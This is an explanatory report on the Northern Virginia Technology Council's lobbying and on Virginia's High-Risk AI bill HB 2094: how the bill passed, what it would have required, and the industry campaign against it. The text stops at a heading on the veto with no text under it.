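# The Northern Virginia Technology Council and Virginia's High-Risk AI Bill (HB 2094)

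## What the Northern Virginia Technology Council is and how it lobbies

The Northern Virginia Technology Council (NVTC) is a trade association for technology companies in Northern Virginia, the part of the state across the Potomac River from Washington, D.C. It has about 500 member organizations and lobbies the state government in Richmond on their behalf. In February 2025, the Virginia General Assembly passed the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act (HB 2094), which would have regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Technology industry groups campaigned against the bill, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025. There is no known public statement from NVTC on the bill. Its public lobbying has mostly been about taxes, especially the sales tax exemption for data centers.

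A state trade association collects dues from companies in one industry and uses part of the money to follow bills, meet legislators and testify on behalf of its members. This lets small firms share lobbyists they could not afford on their own. Large firms usually have their own lobbyists, but an association can present a request as the view of a whole regional industry and take positions that a single company would rather not take under its own name. Most associations also sell networking and events.

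### Members and leaders

A committee of the Fairfax Chamber of Commerce founded NVTC in 1991, according to Innovations of the World's *NVTC*, a promotional profile. One of its early causes was the BPOL tax, a license tax that Virginia localities charge on a business's gross receipts, whether or not it makes a profit. Over the 1990s, NVTC widened its membership to the region's whole technology sector.

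Bobbie Kilberg, a lawyer who had worked for Presidents Nixon, Ford and George H. W. Bush, ran NVTC from 1998 to 2020. Ten years into her tenure, Washingtonian's *Business Leader of the Year* credited NVTC with 1,100 member companies employing 200,000 people. When she announced her retirement, Technical.ly's *Bobbie Kilberg is retiring after 22 years* gave NVTC's own figures as roughly 1,000 members and 350,000 employees. The more recent Innovations of the World profile lists 500 members but the same 350,000 employees. NVTC may have lost small firms and kept big ones, or it may now count differently.

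Jennifer Taylor became the council's president and CEO on September 10, 2020, succeeding Brad Schwartz, who had been acting head that summer. Virginia Business' *Northern Virginia Technology Council names president, CEO* (2020) reported that she had been vice president of industry affairs at the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group based in Arlington.

NVTC says its members range from startups to Fortune 100 technology companies and include universities, nonprofits and service providers (law firms, accountants, banks). The board is similarly varied. At the annual meeting on June 25, 2026, members elected 20 directors to three-year terms, including executives from Amazon Web Services, IBM, Adobe, the data center operator Digital Realty and the electric utility Dominion Energy, and filled a vacancy with a director from SpaceX (NVTC 2026). Gil Dussek, who heads the software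 contractor Gunnison, became chair. Google and Microsoft also have seats, according to NVTC's *Guiding the Future of Our Tech Community*, and the honorary members include the economic development chiefs of Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties. Federal contractors such as Booz Allen and CACI probably shape the board's character more than the consumer technology giants do.

An AI law would have affected these members differently. Some sell AI systems and others only use them, and one director runs Trustible, which sells AI governance software and might well gain customers from regulation. Such a board probably agrees more easily on lower taxes than on AI rules, though this is an inference from the list of names, not something NVTC has said.

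At the same June meeting, NVTC launched a three-year strategic plan with four priorities: "Network," "Voice," "Talent" and "Cultivate." "Voice" covers lobbying, and NVTC defines it only as "championing the technology community."

### The means of influence

NVTC's standing policy agenda is short and general. In it, NVTC asks policymakers to keep Virginia a top state for business by "minimizing taxes and regulation," to preserve the state's right-to-work status (under which a union cannot make membership or dues a condition of employment), and to avoid "negative signals" that might drive companies elsewhere. The rest concerns technical education, apprenticeships, transportation, energy, broadband and money for startups. The agenda doesn't mention AI or data privacy. A general dislike of regulation is consistent with opposing HB 2094, but also with opposing almost any bill that puts duties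 on business, so it is weak evidence about this one.

The successes NVTC advertises are about tax. The Innovations of the World profile credits it with getting a proposed tax on digital goods removed from the state's two-year budget in 2024. On its website, NVTC displays a 2022 award for "tax incentive advocacy" from the Technology Councils of North America, an umbrella group for such associations.

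NVTC retains a law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth, for its daily lobbying in Richmond. The Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), which republishes state disclosure records, lists three Hunton lobbyists who registered for NVTC in May 2025: Eric Link, Myles Louria and Elizabeth Rafferty. They gave their subject as "all matters" related to the region's technology community, so the registrations don't show which bills they worked on. They also registered about two months after the veto of HB 2094, so these records don't show who represented NVTC while the bill was pending.

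On the same day, May 21, 2025, Louria also registered for the Data Center Coalition, the trade group of the companies that build and run data centers, according to VPAP. A Hunton colleague, Adisa Muse, followed six days later. Louria also sits on NVTC's Senior Executive Advisory Committee. That is a closer tie than a law firm usually has with a client, and it would make it easy for the two groups to coordinate, but it doesn't prove that they did. Hunton has more than 50 clients in Virginia, according to VPAP's *Hunton Andrews Kurth*, from TikTok and Waymo to the supermarket chain Food Lion and the state's golf course superintendents, and there is no reason to assume that they all want the same laws. A position the Data Center Coalition takes is NVTC's only if NVTC has also taken it.

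NVTC briefs its members privately. One online briefing, announced in *2026 Virginia General Assembly Session Debrief* (2026), was scheduled for an hour on May 6, 2026. The council's policy advisors would cover AI, data governance, cybersecurity and the unfinished budget. In the notice, NVTC said "industry advocacy" had played "a meaningful role in shaping outcomes" that year, but it did not name the outcomes.

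Its events also bring members and officials together. For example, VPAP's *Nova Technology Council* reports that the annual banquet on October 30, 2013, at the Ritz-Carlton in Tysons, cost $170,761 and had 629 attendees, including 22 state officials. That is about $271 per person, or just under $6,000 for the 22 officials.

NVTC also has a political action committee, TechPAC, a separate fund that collects donations and passes them on to politicians. NVTC's *Advocating for the Region's Tech Community* describes it as a way to ensure that the sector "has a voice" in Richmond. Among the periods for which TechPAC's state filings give a full list of names, the busiest was October 8 to December 31, 2023, when it reported six contributions totaling $24,000. All 140 seats in the General Assembly were up for election that year.

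| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Frantz, Blue Delta Capital Partners | October 24, 2023 | $2,500 |
| Amazon | October 28, 2023 | $5,000 |
| Bobbie Kilberg, former NVTC chief executive | November 27, 2023 | $5,000 |
| Cox Communications | December 5, 2023 | $5,500 |
| Yahoo | December 8, 2023 | $5,000 |
| Covanta Energy | December 13, 2023 | $1,000 |

Earlier that year, on August 7, NVTC TechPAC (2023) received $747 from David Casey, the head of government relations at the contractor Maximus. Several of these donors are NVTC insiders. Frantz is on its executive committee, and its chair from 2023 to 2025 came from Maximus.

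TechPAC spent $31,500 in the last quarter of 2023, more than it took in, and every payment was dated November 1, six days before the election. Twenty-nine candidates received $500 or $1,000 each. They came from both parties and included most of the candidates a business lobby would want to know, among them Don Scott, who became speaker of the House of Delegates two months later; Luke Torian and L. Louise Lucas, who went on to chair the two budget committees; and the Republicans Terry Kilgore and Ryan McDougle. Michelle Maldonado, who later sponsored HB 2094, received $1,000. The largest payment, $5,000, went to Spirit of Virginia, Governor Youngkin's political action committee, and another $2,000 went to the Republican Commonwealth Leadership PAC.

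The $5,000 to the governor who vetoed HB 2094 and the $1,000 to the delegate who wrote it came more than a year before the bill passed. Payments this small and this widely spread seem intended to maintain good relations with everyone rather than to influence this bill. By comparison, *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) for the political reform group Issue One, puts Amazon's own political donations in Virginia at $277,500 in 2020 alone.

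In the spring after the veto, from April 1 to May 25, 2025, NVTC TechPAC (2025) reported no contributions and one expense, $3,500 for a place at a retreat of the Democratic caucuses. It had $63,425.97 left.

### How a Virginia bill becomes law

The General Assembly has a House of Delegates with 100 members and a Senate with 40. Its regular session opens in January and lasts only 60 days in even-numbered years and about 45 in odd-numbered ones. Each bill goes first to a committee, and often to a subcommittee, where it can fail. If it gets through, it needs a vote of the full chamber and then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. Between sessions, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), made up largely of legislators, studies technology questions. A committee that finds a technology bill too hard to settle in a few weeks can send it to JCOTS and take it up again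 the next year. The governor may sign a bill that has passed both chambers, propose amendments or veto it. Legislators return in the spring for a short "reconvened session" to consider amendments and vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators if everyone attends.

This calendar favors people who bring bill text that is already drafted. NVTC counted more than 3,600 bills introduced in the 2026 session, which adjourned on March 14. Zeng and colleagues argue that state legislatures with few staff come to depend on lobbyists for drafting and expertise, and their main example is from Virginia.

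### The Consumer Data Protection Act

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 was the second broad state consumer privacy law, after California's. Its sponsors introduced it on January 20, 2021, Governor Ralph Northam signed it on March 2, and it took effect at the start of 2023. It covers companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Virginians a year, or at least 25,000 if the company earns more than half its revenue from selling such data. Consumers may ask a company whether it holds data about them, and may get a copy, correct the data or have it deleted. The company needs consent before it processes "sensitive" data, such as health diagnoses or precise location. For most other data, consumers must opt out if they do not want the company to sell it or use it for targeted advertising or some kinds of profiling.

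Profiling here means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their health, finances or behavior. People can opt out only where the profiling feeds into a decision with legal or "similarly significant" effects, for instance on lending, housing, insurance, education or health care. HB 2094 covered much the same decisions four years later. The privacy act lets people opt out of profiling but does not require the profiling to be fair. It also exempts data that employers hold on applicants and staff, so it is of little use to someone whose job application a program has rejected.

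Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Consumers cannot sue, and a company notified of a violation has 30 days to fix it and avoid a lawsuit.

Privacy groups disliked nearly all of this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that the bill had "almost no teeth" and objected that companies could charge customers more if they opted out. In Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021), its privacy director, Susan Grant, pointed out that opting out of targeted advertising does not stop the tracking behind it, and that the opt-out does not cover ads based on what people do on a company's own site. The federation also complained that a House committee had called none of the consumer groups that signed up to testify on February 15. After the bill passed, EFF and four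 other groups asked Northam to veto it or add a reenactment clause, which would have required the legislature to pass it again. They got neither, though the act did set up a working group to suggest improvements. The dispute has continued, and in March 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy research center in Washington, urged Governor Abigail Spanberger to sign an amendment that would ban the sale of precise location data.

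The act's reputation comes more from the origin of its text than from any of its provisions. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), an investigation based on hundreds of internal Amazon documents and more than 70 interviews, reported that Amazon raised its political donations in Virginia tenfold and then persuaded lawmakers to pass a bill "that Amazon itself wrote." Amazon replied that the story relied on early, incomplete drafts of documents and had a flawed premise. It said it opposed only "poorly crafted" state bills and would prefer one national law.

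The point about Virginia stands despite that reply, because the bill's Senate sponsor, Dave Marsden, has confirmed it. He told The Markup, in an article carried by The Next Web (2022), that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Zeng and colleagues identify the lobbyist as Meade Spotts, a contractor whom VPAP still listed as a lobbyist for Amazon Web Services in December 2025. They add that Amazon steered Marsden to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Amazon helps fund, and that Marsden then presented one of the think tank's staff to a Senate committee as a neutral expert.

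Still, it is safer to say only that Amazon wrote the first draft. Marsden told the committee that he had held calls with dozens of stakeholders and considered "all kinds of amendments." The text was also hardly original to Amazon. The Consumer Federation of America called it nearly identical to the Washington Privacy Act, which Microsoft had led the push for in Washington State and which had already failed there.

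It is unknown whether NVTC played any part in the 2021 privacy act. No NVTC statement for or against the act has come to light, and neither the Issue One study of Virginia nor the consumer groups' protests mention NVTC. Amazon has worked through trade associations elsewhere. Reuters found that in Washington State it took no public position on a bill about biometric data, such as face scans and voice recordings, and left the opposition at hearings to trade groups that it funded. In Virginia, though, Amazon and Microsoft both testified for the privacy bill under their own names, so they had less need of a local association to do it for them. Amazon gave $5,000 to TechPAC two years after the act, and its executive was elected to NVTC's board five years after, so these ties don't show what NVTC did in 2021.

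## Virginia's two approaches to AI, and how HB 2094 passed, 2024 to February 2025

Governor Youngkin regulated AI in the state's own agencies, which he could do without the legislature. Delegate Michelle Maldonado wanted rules for private companies, which required a statute. The two efforts began nine days apart in January 2024 and did not conflict at first. The Republican Standard's *Youngkin Looks To Change State Policy On AI* (2024) reported that Maldonado saw the governor's order as a positive step while continuing to pursue legislation on operating standards and discrimination.

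### The governor's orders

Youngkin signed Executive Order 30 on January 18, 2024. It put AI standards into force for executive branch agencies, including public universities, and issued guidelines for using AI in education. In *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his office said $600,000 from his proposed budget would pay for pilot projects to test the standards. The order imposed no duties on private employers, lenders or landlords.

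The Virginia Information Technologies Agency's *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires a state agency to show first that an AI system would benefit Virginians and suit the task better than other technology. The agency then enters the system in a central registry. Its technology and security officers review the entry, followed by the state's chief information officer and the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency. Reviewers must verify that the system will not discriminate unlawfully. Agencies must label decisions that AI made or helped to make. If AI makes a decision about a member of the public, the agency must disclose how the AI reached it, what part people played and whether the person can appeal.

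HB 2094 would have put similar duties on companies. But it had no equivalent to the state's rule barring its own agencies from using "blackbox" AI, whose workings nobody can explain, for any decision or approval.

Approvals were slow. According to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025), researchers at the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's audit agency, found that the state had approved only 90 of about 182 submitted uses by October 31, 2025, and reported growing frustration among agencies.

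Executive Order 30 also called for a task force of outside experts, which Youngkin announced nine months later, in October 2024. The announcement, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), mentions ten experts, but the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names twelve. Three of the twelve work at technology policy think tanks (two at the Foundation for American Innovation and one at the Institute for Progress), and four have posts at Virginia universities. Two lead national education nonprofits, two founded their own firms, and one is a former vice mayor of Alexandria. None is listed as representing NVTC, any other technology trade association, or a consumer or civil rights group.

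The task force's duties included advising on AI legislation. Its final report, *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy*, came out on January 14, 2026, in Youngkin's last week in office and long after the veto. The members argued that civil rights, privacy and consumer protection laws already deal with most misuses of AI, and that legislators should identify a gap in existing law before passing a new law. But they also recommended telling people whether and how AI was used in decisions that affect them, much as HB 2094 would have required companies to do.

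Youngkin issued two more AI orders in 2025. Executive Order 46, on February 11, banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI application from state devices and networks, as his office reported in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025). Employees and contractors who had already installed it had one day to delete it. Executive Order 51, on July 11, started a pilot in which an AI tool scans the state's regulations and guidance for redundant or wordy passages and conflicts with statutes. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) reports that the state had cut regulatory requirements by 26.8 percent before introducing the tool. The announcements of all these orders quote only state officials, so they don't show what NVTC or other technology groups thought of them.

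### From HB 747 to HB 2094

Maldonado's first bill, HB 747, went further than HB 2094 in some ways. As introduced in January 2024, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) covered high-risk systems but also put duties on developers of any generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images, audio or video. For systems developed or substantially modified on or after October 1, 2024, developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data for bias and complete an impact assessment before release. These duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the system to make decisions about loans or jobs.

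On January 31, NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurance companies, asked a House subcommittee to take insurance out of HB 747 because the state's insurance code already set standards. On February 5, the House technology committee put the bill off until 2025 by voice vote, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024).

In the meantime, the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) studied the bill. Its *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) shows that it assigned HB 747 to a four-member AI subcommittee that included Maldonado. In July, Ryan Harkins, a policy director at Microsoft, spoke to the full commission about trust in AI. Microsoft has a seat on NVTC's board, but Harkins was speaking for Microsoft. In September, Gates Palissery, a doctoral student on a legislative fellowship, compared HB 747 with Colorado's new law and with measures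 in Maryland and Connecticut. Palissery explained that a system with no data on race can still discriminate by race if it relies on a proxy such as zip code.

The subcommittee's chair, Senator Adam Ebbin, asked staff to draft a bill combining HB 747 with a bill on AI in public bodies. On December 3, 2024, JCOTS endorsed HB 747 only "in concept" because the final version wasn't ready. The legislature still had separate bills in 2025, with HB 2046 for public bodies and HB 2094 for companies.

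Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. HB 747 had one sponsor, while HB 2094 ended up with 23. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) gives these votes:

| Date in 2025 | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology subcommittee | 6–4 |
| January 27 | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 |
| February 4 | House of Delegates | 51–47 |
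| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Senate | 21–19 |
| February 20 | House of Delegates, on the Senate's version | 52–46 |

Democrats held 51 seats in the House and 21 in the Senate, so the bill probably had little or no Republican support. The bill also fell well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

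Three committees each replaced the bill's whole text. On February 3 the House rejected its technology committee's version, adopted the Appropriations Committee's version and added amendments from Maldonado. The Senate technology committee replaced that text on February 12, and its version became the final bill.

NVTC did not submit a written comment for the bill's first hearing. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/27/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025) lists seven organizations that commented on HB 2094. Four were national industry groups: TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and the Electronic Transactions Association. NVTC may still have testified orally or discussed the bill privately.

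### What the final bill covered

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), the final (enrolled) text that both chambers passed, would have taken effect on July 1, 2026. It classified an AI system as high-risk if the system's specific purpose was to make consequential decisions about consumers on its own, or to be a "substantial factor" in them. Consequential decisions fell into nine categories: release from prison or court supervision, education, access to employment, financial services, health care, housing, insurance, marital status and legal services.

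The bill did not apply to government bodies. Governments grant parole and pardons, so the first item on the list probably had little effect.

Most disputes about coverage would have been about how much people relied on the AI. Its output was a "substantial factor" only if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using the output without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human."

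The "or" here is ambiguous. In ordinary English, "without A or B" usually means with neither. On that reading, any human involvement would take a system outside the law, even an employee who clicked "approve" on every result without looking. The attorney general could have argued instead that a system was high-risk if either kind of human attention was missing. The bill required courts to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly, which favors that second reading, but the governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

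The bill exempted some systems whatever their role in a decision. A system was not high-risk if it was intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person had already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The bill also excluded 19 kinds of technology. Many were uncontroversial, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters. The list also included chatbots that gave information or recommendations, as long as they had a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content.

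The bill also had exemptions for whole industries. It largely exempted insurers under state supervision, as NAMIC had wanted. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if their regulators had guidance or rules on high-risk AI. Other exemptions covered telehealth, many uses of AI by health care providers, and systems that a federal agency had approved.

### What companies had to do

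HB 2094 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give their customers documents describing a system's intended uses, known limits, testing and discrimination risks, with instructions for monitoring it. A developer that substantially changed a system had 90 days to update its documents. Developers of high-risk generative systems also had to make the images, audio and video they produced detectable as synthetic, with some exceptions. HB 2094 kept only this part of HB 747's broader duties on generative AI.

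A deployer had more to do. It needed a risk management program with named processes and staff, and it had to complete an impact assessment before first using the system and again before relying on a significant update. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose and any foreseeable risk of discrimination, with the steps taken against it
- the kinds of data going in and the outputs coming out
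- measures of performance, reliability and known limits
- disclosure to consumers, monitoring and human oversight.

The deployer had to keep these records for at least three years after it last used the system. It had to publish a summary of how it managed discrimination risks, but not the full assessment, which the attorney general could demand during an investigation.

The bill required companies to tell consumers, no later than when the system interacted with them, what it was for, what it measured and how it fed into the decision. People who received an adverse decision could also get the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where practicable. But these rights applied only if the decision used personal data beyond what the person had given the company directly. The company could also refuse an appeal that was not in the person's "best interest,"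 for example because delay might endanger the person's life.

Under the bill, a system that conformed to the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to meet the related requirements. In any suit by the attorney general, a company that met the bill's requirements would also be presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could try to rebut that presumption with evidence.

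Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Before suing, the office had to consider whether the company could fix the problem, and could give it 45 days to do so. A company that found and fixed its own violation within 45 days, reported it and otherwise complied had a defense. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if willful, plus legal costs.

### An example from hiring

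It isn't certain that the bill would have protected job applicants ranked by a company's software, because it defined "consumer" to exclude a person "acting in a commercial or employment context." But Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, pointed out that consequential decisions included "access to employment," which suggests that applicants were covered. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the mention of employment would have almost no effect. Existing employees seeking a promotion would have had a weaker claim.

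In the first version of the example, a recruiter reads the applications, treats the software's ranking as one consideration and sometimes interviews people near the bottom. The ranking is not the principal basis for the decision, so the software is not high-risk. Neither the company nor the vendor has any duty under HB 2094, and no one has to tell the applicants that software ranked them. Ordinary employment discrimination law still applies.

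In the second version, the software rejects everyone below a certain score without a person looking at them. The vendor must then give its documentation to the company, and the company needs the risk program, the impact assessment and the public summary. The company must also tell applicants the result without undue delay.

Even then, the company could argue that it need not notify applicants, because software scoring résumés in the background never "interacts" with anyone. It would have to give rejected applicants reasons and an appeal if it also bought data about them from another firm, but not if it scored only what they submitted.

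Many employers probably fall between the two versions. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, a person is involved in the hiring, but nobody has considered the other 480. Whether the bill covers these employers depends on how the unclear "or" is read.

The maximum penalty would also depend on how a court counted violations. If the company owed notices to those 480 people and sent none, and each missing notice counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $480,000, or $4.8 million if the failure was willful. If the court treated the failure as a single violation, the maximum would be $1,000, or $10,000 if willful.

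### Supporters and critics

Maldonado argued that companies using AI for important decisions needed operating standards and that people needed protection from discrimination. Existing Virginia law left a gap. Executive Order 30 applied only to the state's own agencies, and the Consumer Data Protection Act exempted data on job applicants. Discrimination was already illegal, but an applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to suspect that the software was biased. The bill's duties to test, document and disclose would have made such bias easier to find.

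The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle group that favors AI regulation, also argued that the burden on companies would be modest. In its article *Victory in Virginia*, the coalition's Jai Jaisimha pointed out that a company could reuse an impact assessment it had done for an equivalent law elsewhere.

EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America supported the bill's goal but thought it too weak. On February 16, 2025, three days before the Senate vote, they urged senators to amend the bill or oppose it. Their letter, EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), listed eight changes. The groups wanted an outright ban on AI tools that discriminate, no presumption in favor of companies, and a right for consumers to sue. They also asked senators to tighten the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor," include workers, drop the "best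 interest" exception to appeals, and narrow the exemptions for industries and for trade secrets.

The hiring example supports several of these complaints, especially the one about "substantial factor." The groups' objection that the presumption would let companies avoid liability for discrimination is weaker, because the presumption applied only to the attorney general's suits under this law, and the bill left existing rights to sue over discrimination intact. The trade secret complaint was fair, since a company could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general, though it had to say it was doing so.

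The letter came four days after the Senate technology committee settled on the bill's text. None of the eight changes appears in the enrolled bill.

### Comparison with Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, and HB 2094 followed that law's structure. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) noted that Virginia would be the second state with such a law. Other law firms thought Virginia's version was easier on business. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) called the bill's language more "industry-friendly," and Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* described it as narrower, with clearer disclosure duties and trade secret protections.

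The biggest difference was how much the AI had to influence a decision. In Colorado's original text, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, even if it was not the principal basis. The recruiter who reads every application but consults the ranking would therefore probably have been using a high-risk system in Colorado, though not in Virginia. Colorado also defined a consumer as a resident of the state, so a job applicant who lived there counted whether or not they were acting in an "employment context."

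## The campaign against HB 2094, the veto and its aftermath, 2025 to 2026

Opponents began asking for a veto before the legislature had finished passing HB 2094. On February 19, 2025, the day the Senate approved the bill by two votes, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, wrote to Governor Youngkin urging him to veto it. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, sent a similar letter the next day, when the House accepted the Senate's version.

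The most visible opponent was Chamber of Progress, a coalition that CIO Dive says is backed by dozens of technology companies. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payments companies, also opposed the bill. TechNet and the Business Software Alliance filed comments for the January hearing, but the Virginia House of Delegates comment page doesn't show their positions.

Some in the industry supported the bill. Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate technology committee they supported the amended version. Maldonado told the same committee that everyone who had lobbied its members had got some of what they wanted from the bill, but not all of it.

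### Whether existing law was enough

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted Virginia to apply its existing laws, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, and to write new ones only for harms those laws missed. It complained that the General Assembly had never identified those harms. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, argued in Cardinal News that bias exists offline too, so the state should strengthen and enforce its general civil rights laws instead of singling out AI.

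The payments companies made this argument more specifically. In its comment to the Virginia House of Delegates, their association pointed out that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already applies to lending decisions made with AI. It asked legislators to remove financial services from the bill because it feared the bill would cover harmless software that sorts a customer's expenses for tax purposes. That example was weak, because sorting expenses doesn't decide whether anyone gets a loan. The final bill kept financial services but made it easier for banks and mortgage lenders to comply.

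Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition replied that the bill would hold developers accountable and, by naming recognized risk standards, make clear what companies had to do. According to Andrews, Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, an opponent of the bill, argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination came from a system's training data or from the person who approved its decision, and she wanted the same remedies to apply either way. But if the cause is that hard to find, that is a good reason to make companies test their systems and keep records, as HB 2094 would have done.

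The U.S. Chamber's complaint about the missing legal analysis is harder to answer, because the comparison JCOTS heard in 2024 was with other states' laws, not Virginia's.

Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, thought the bill would permit discrimination. The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants or customers. Padfield argued that this was illegal after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The objection seems overstated, since that case was about which applicants a college admits, while the exclusion was about how many people get to apply.

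### The burden on small firms

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's privacy act, had no explicit relief for small businesses. The privacy act applies only to companies that handle many people's data. HB 2094 had no such threshold, so a ten-person firm using a high-risk system would have needed a risk program and an impact assessment, just as a bank would.

The U.S. Chamber also cited its own finding that 98 percent of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. That figure is a poor measure of how many the bill would have covered, because most such tools aren't used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

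Supporters thought the duties were manageable. Cappio called the obligations on deployers reasonable in practice, but conceded that the bill might put too much on deployers and too little on developers. The concession matters because a small business is much more likely to buy an AI system than to build one.

R Street added that the bill could expose startups to frivolous lawsuits. But only the attorney general could have sued under HB 2094.

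### Conflicting state rules

In a January 27 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that HB 2094 could add to a "growing patchwork" of state AI laws. A company operating nationally might have to work out separately for each state what counts as high-risk and what it must disclose.

The Transparency Coalition answered in *Victory in Virginia* that a company could use an assessment done for one state in another. That would have reduced the duplicated paperwork, but the company would still have needed legal work to check its software against both Virginia's and Colorado's definitions of high-risk.

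R Street preferred to compare the bill with Europe's rules, which it blamed for destroying competition and investment there. CSIS, a Washington think tank, made a more careful comparison in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next*. Virginia's bill, like the European Union's AI Act, sorted AI by the risk of its use, an approach that industry has long asked for, but only the AI Act bans some uses outright.

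### The $290 million estimate

The best-known number in the campaign came from Chamber of Progress, which estimated in February 2025 that complying with HB 2094 could cost $290 million. Kovacevich repeated the estimate in Cardinal News and added that each model update would bring further costs. He did not explain how his group calculated the figure, including how many companies it counted, what price it assumed for an impact assessment, or whether the total covers one year or several. It is also unclear which version of the bill the group used.

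Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and the total is about 17 percent of that. This seems high for a bill that excluded most uses of AI, though many of the businesses paying would have been banks, landlords and employers outside the sector.

After the veto, National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), a summary by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, gave a much smaller figure for the cost to AI developers, "nearly $30 million", without citing a source. Youngkin's veto message contains no cost estimate, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for his because it appears between two sentences about his reasons. Another article in the National Law Review attributes the same amount to unnamed industry analysts.

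The $30 million figure might cover developers alone, and the $290 million figure everyone. Or someone may have misplaced a decimal point, since $29 million is "nearly $30 million." It is impossible to tell without the underlying calculation.

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that opposed the bill, estimated costs per company instead. Its policy director, Caleb Taylor, said in January that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. At those rates, 29 large corporations would be enough to reach $290 million, as would 29,000 small businesses at the bottom of the range. Any total therefore depends heavily on how many companies the law would have covered, which depended on the bill's unclear wording about human involvement.

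The cost to the state was easier to estimate. The attorney general's office expected to need three more employees, at $425,475 a year.

HB 2094 would certainly have cost companies something, and probably more per employee at small firms, but none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much.

### What NVTC did

No letter, testimony, coalition signature or member bulletin from NVTC on HB 2094 has been found, though NVTC may have lobbied on the bill privately.

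Virginia's lobbying disclosures can't settle what position NVTC took on HB 2094. Lobbyists must report each year on what they tried to influence, but they don't have to name bills, and VPAP's *Bills/Issues* reports that fewer than one in five clients do. Registrations are no more reliable. Three lobbyists for the U.S. Chamber registered in October 2024 for "Artificial intelligence legislation," according to VPAP. But January, whose group openly fought the bill, registered that October only for matters "regarding technological innovation," as VPAP's *Chamber of Progress* shows. NVTC's lobbyists filed equally vague registrations after the veto, which would fit a group that had opposed the bill, supported it or ignored it.

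NVTC's counterpart in Richmond, rvatech, was more open about its work. rvatech (2025) told members in its report on the 2025 session that Nick Serfass and others had regularly been at the Capitol, testifying in committees and advocating for the industry, and it listed AI regulation first among its topics. The report did not mention HB 2094 by name or take a side on AI regulation, and any position rvatech held would not be evidence of NVTC's.

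NVTC has since shortened its policy agenda and has not added AI to it. The council does campaign publicly on some issues. In March 2026, it issued a press release opposing a Senate plan to end the data center exemption early (NVTC, 2026). Its silence on HB 2094 therefore suggests that the bill was a lower priority or that its members disagreed about it, but there is no direct evidence for either.

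### The veto

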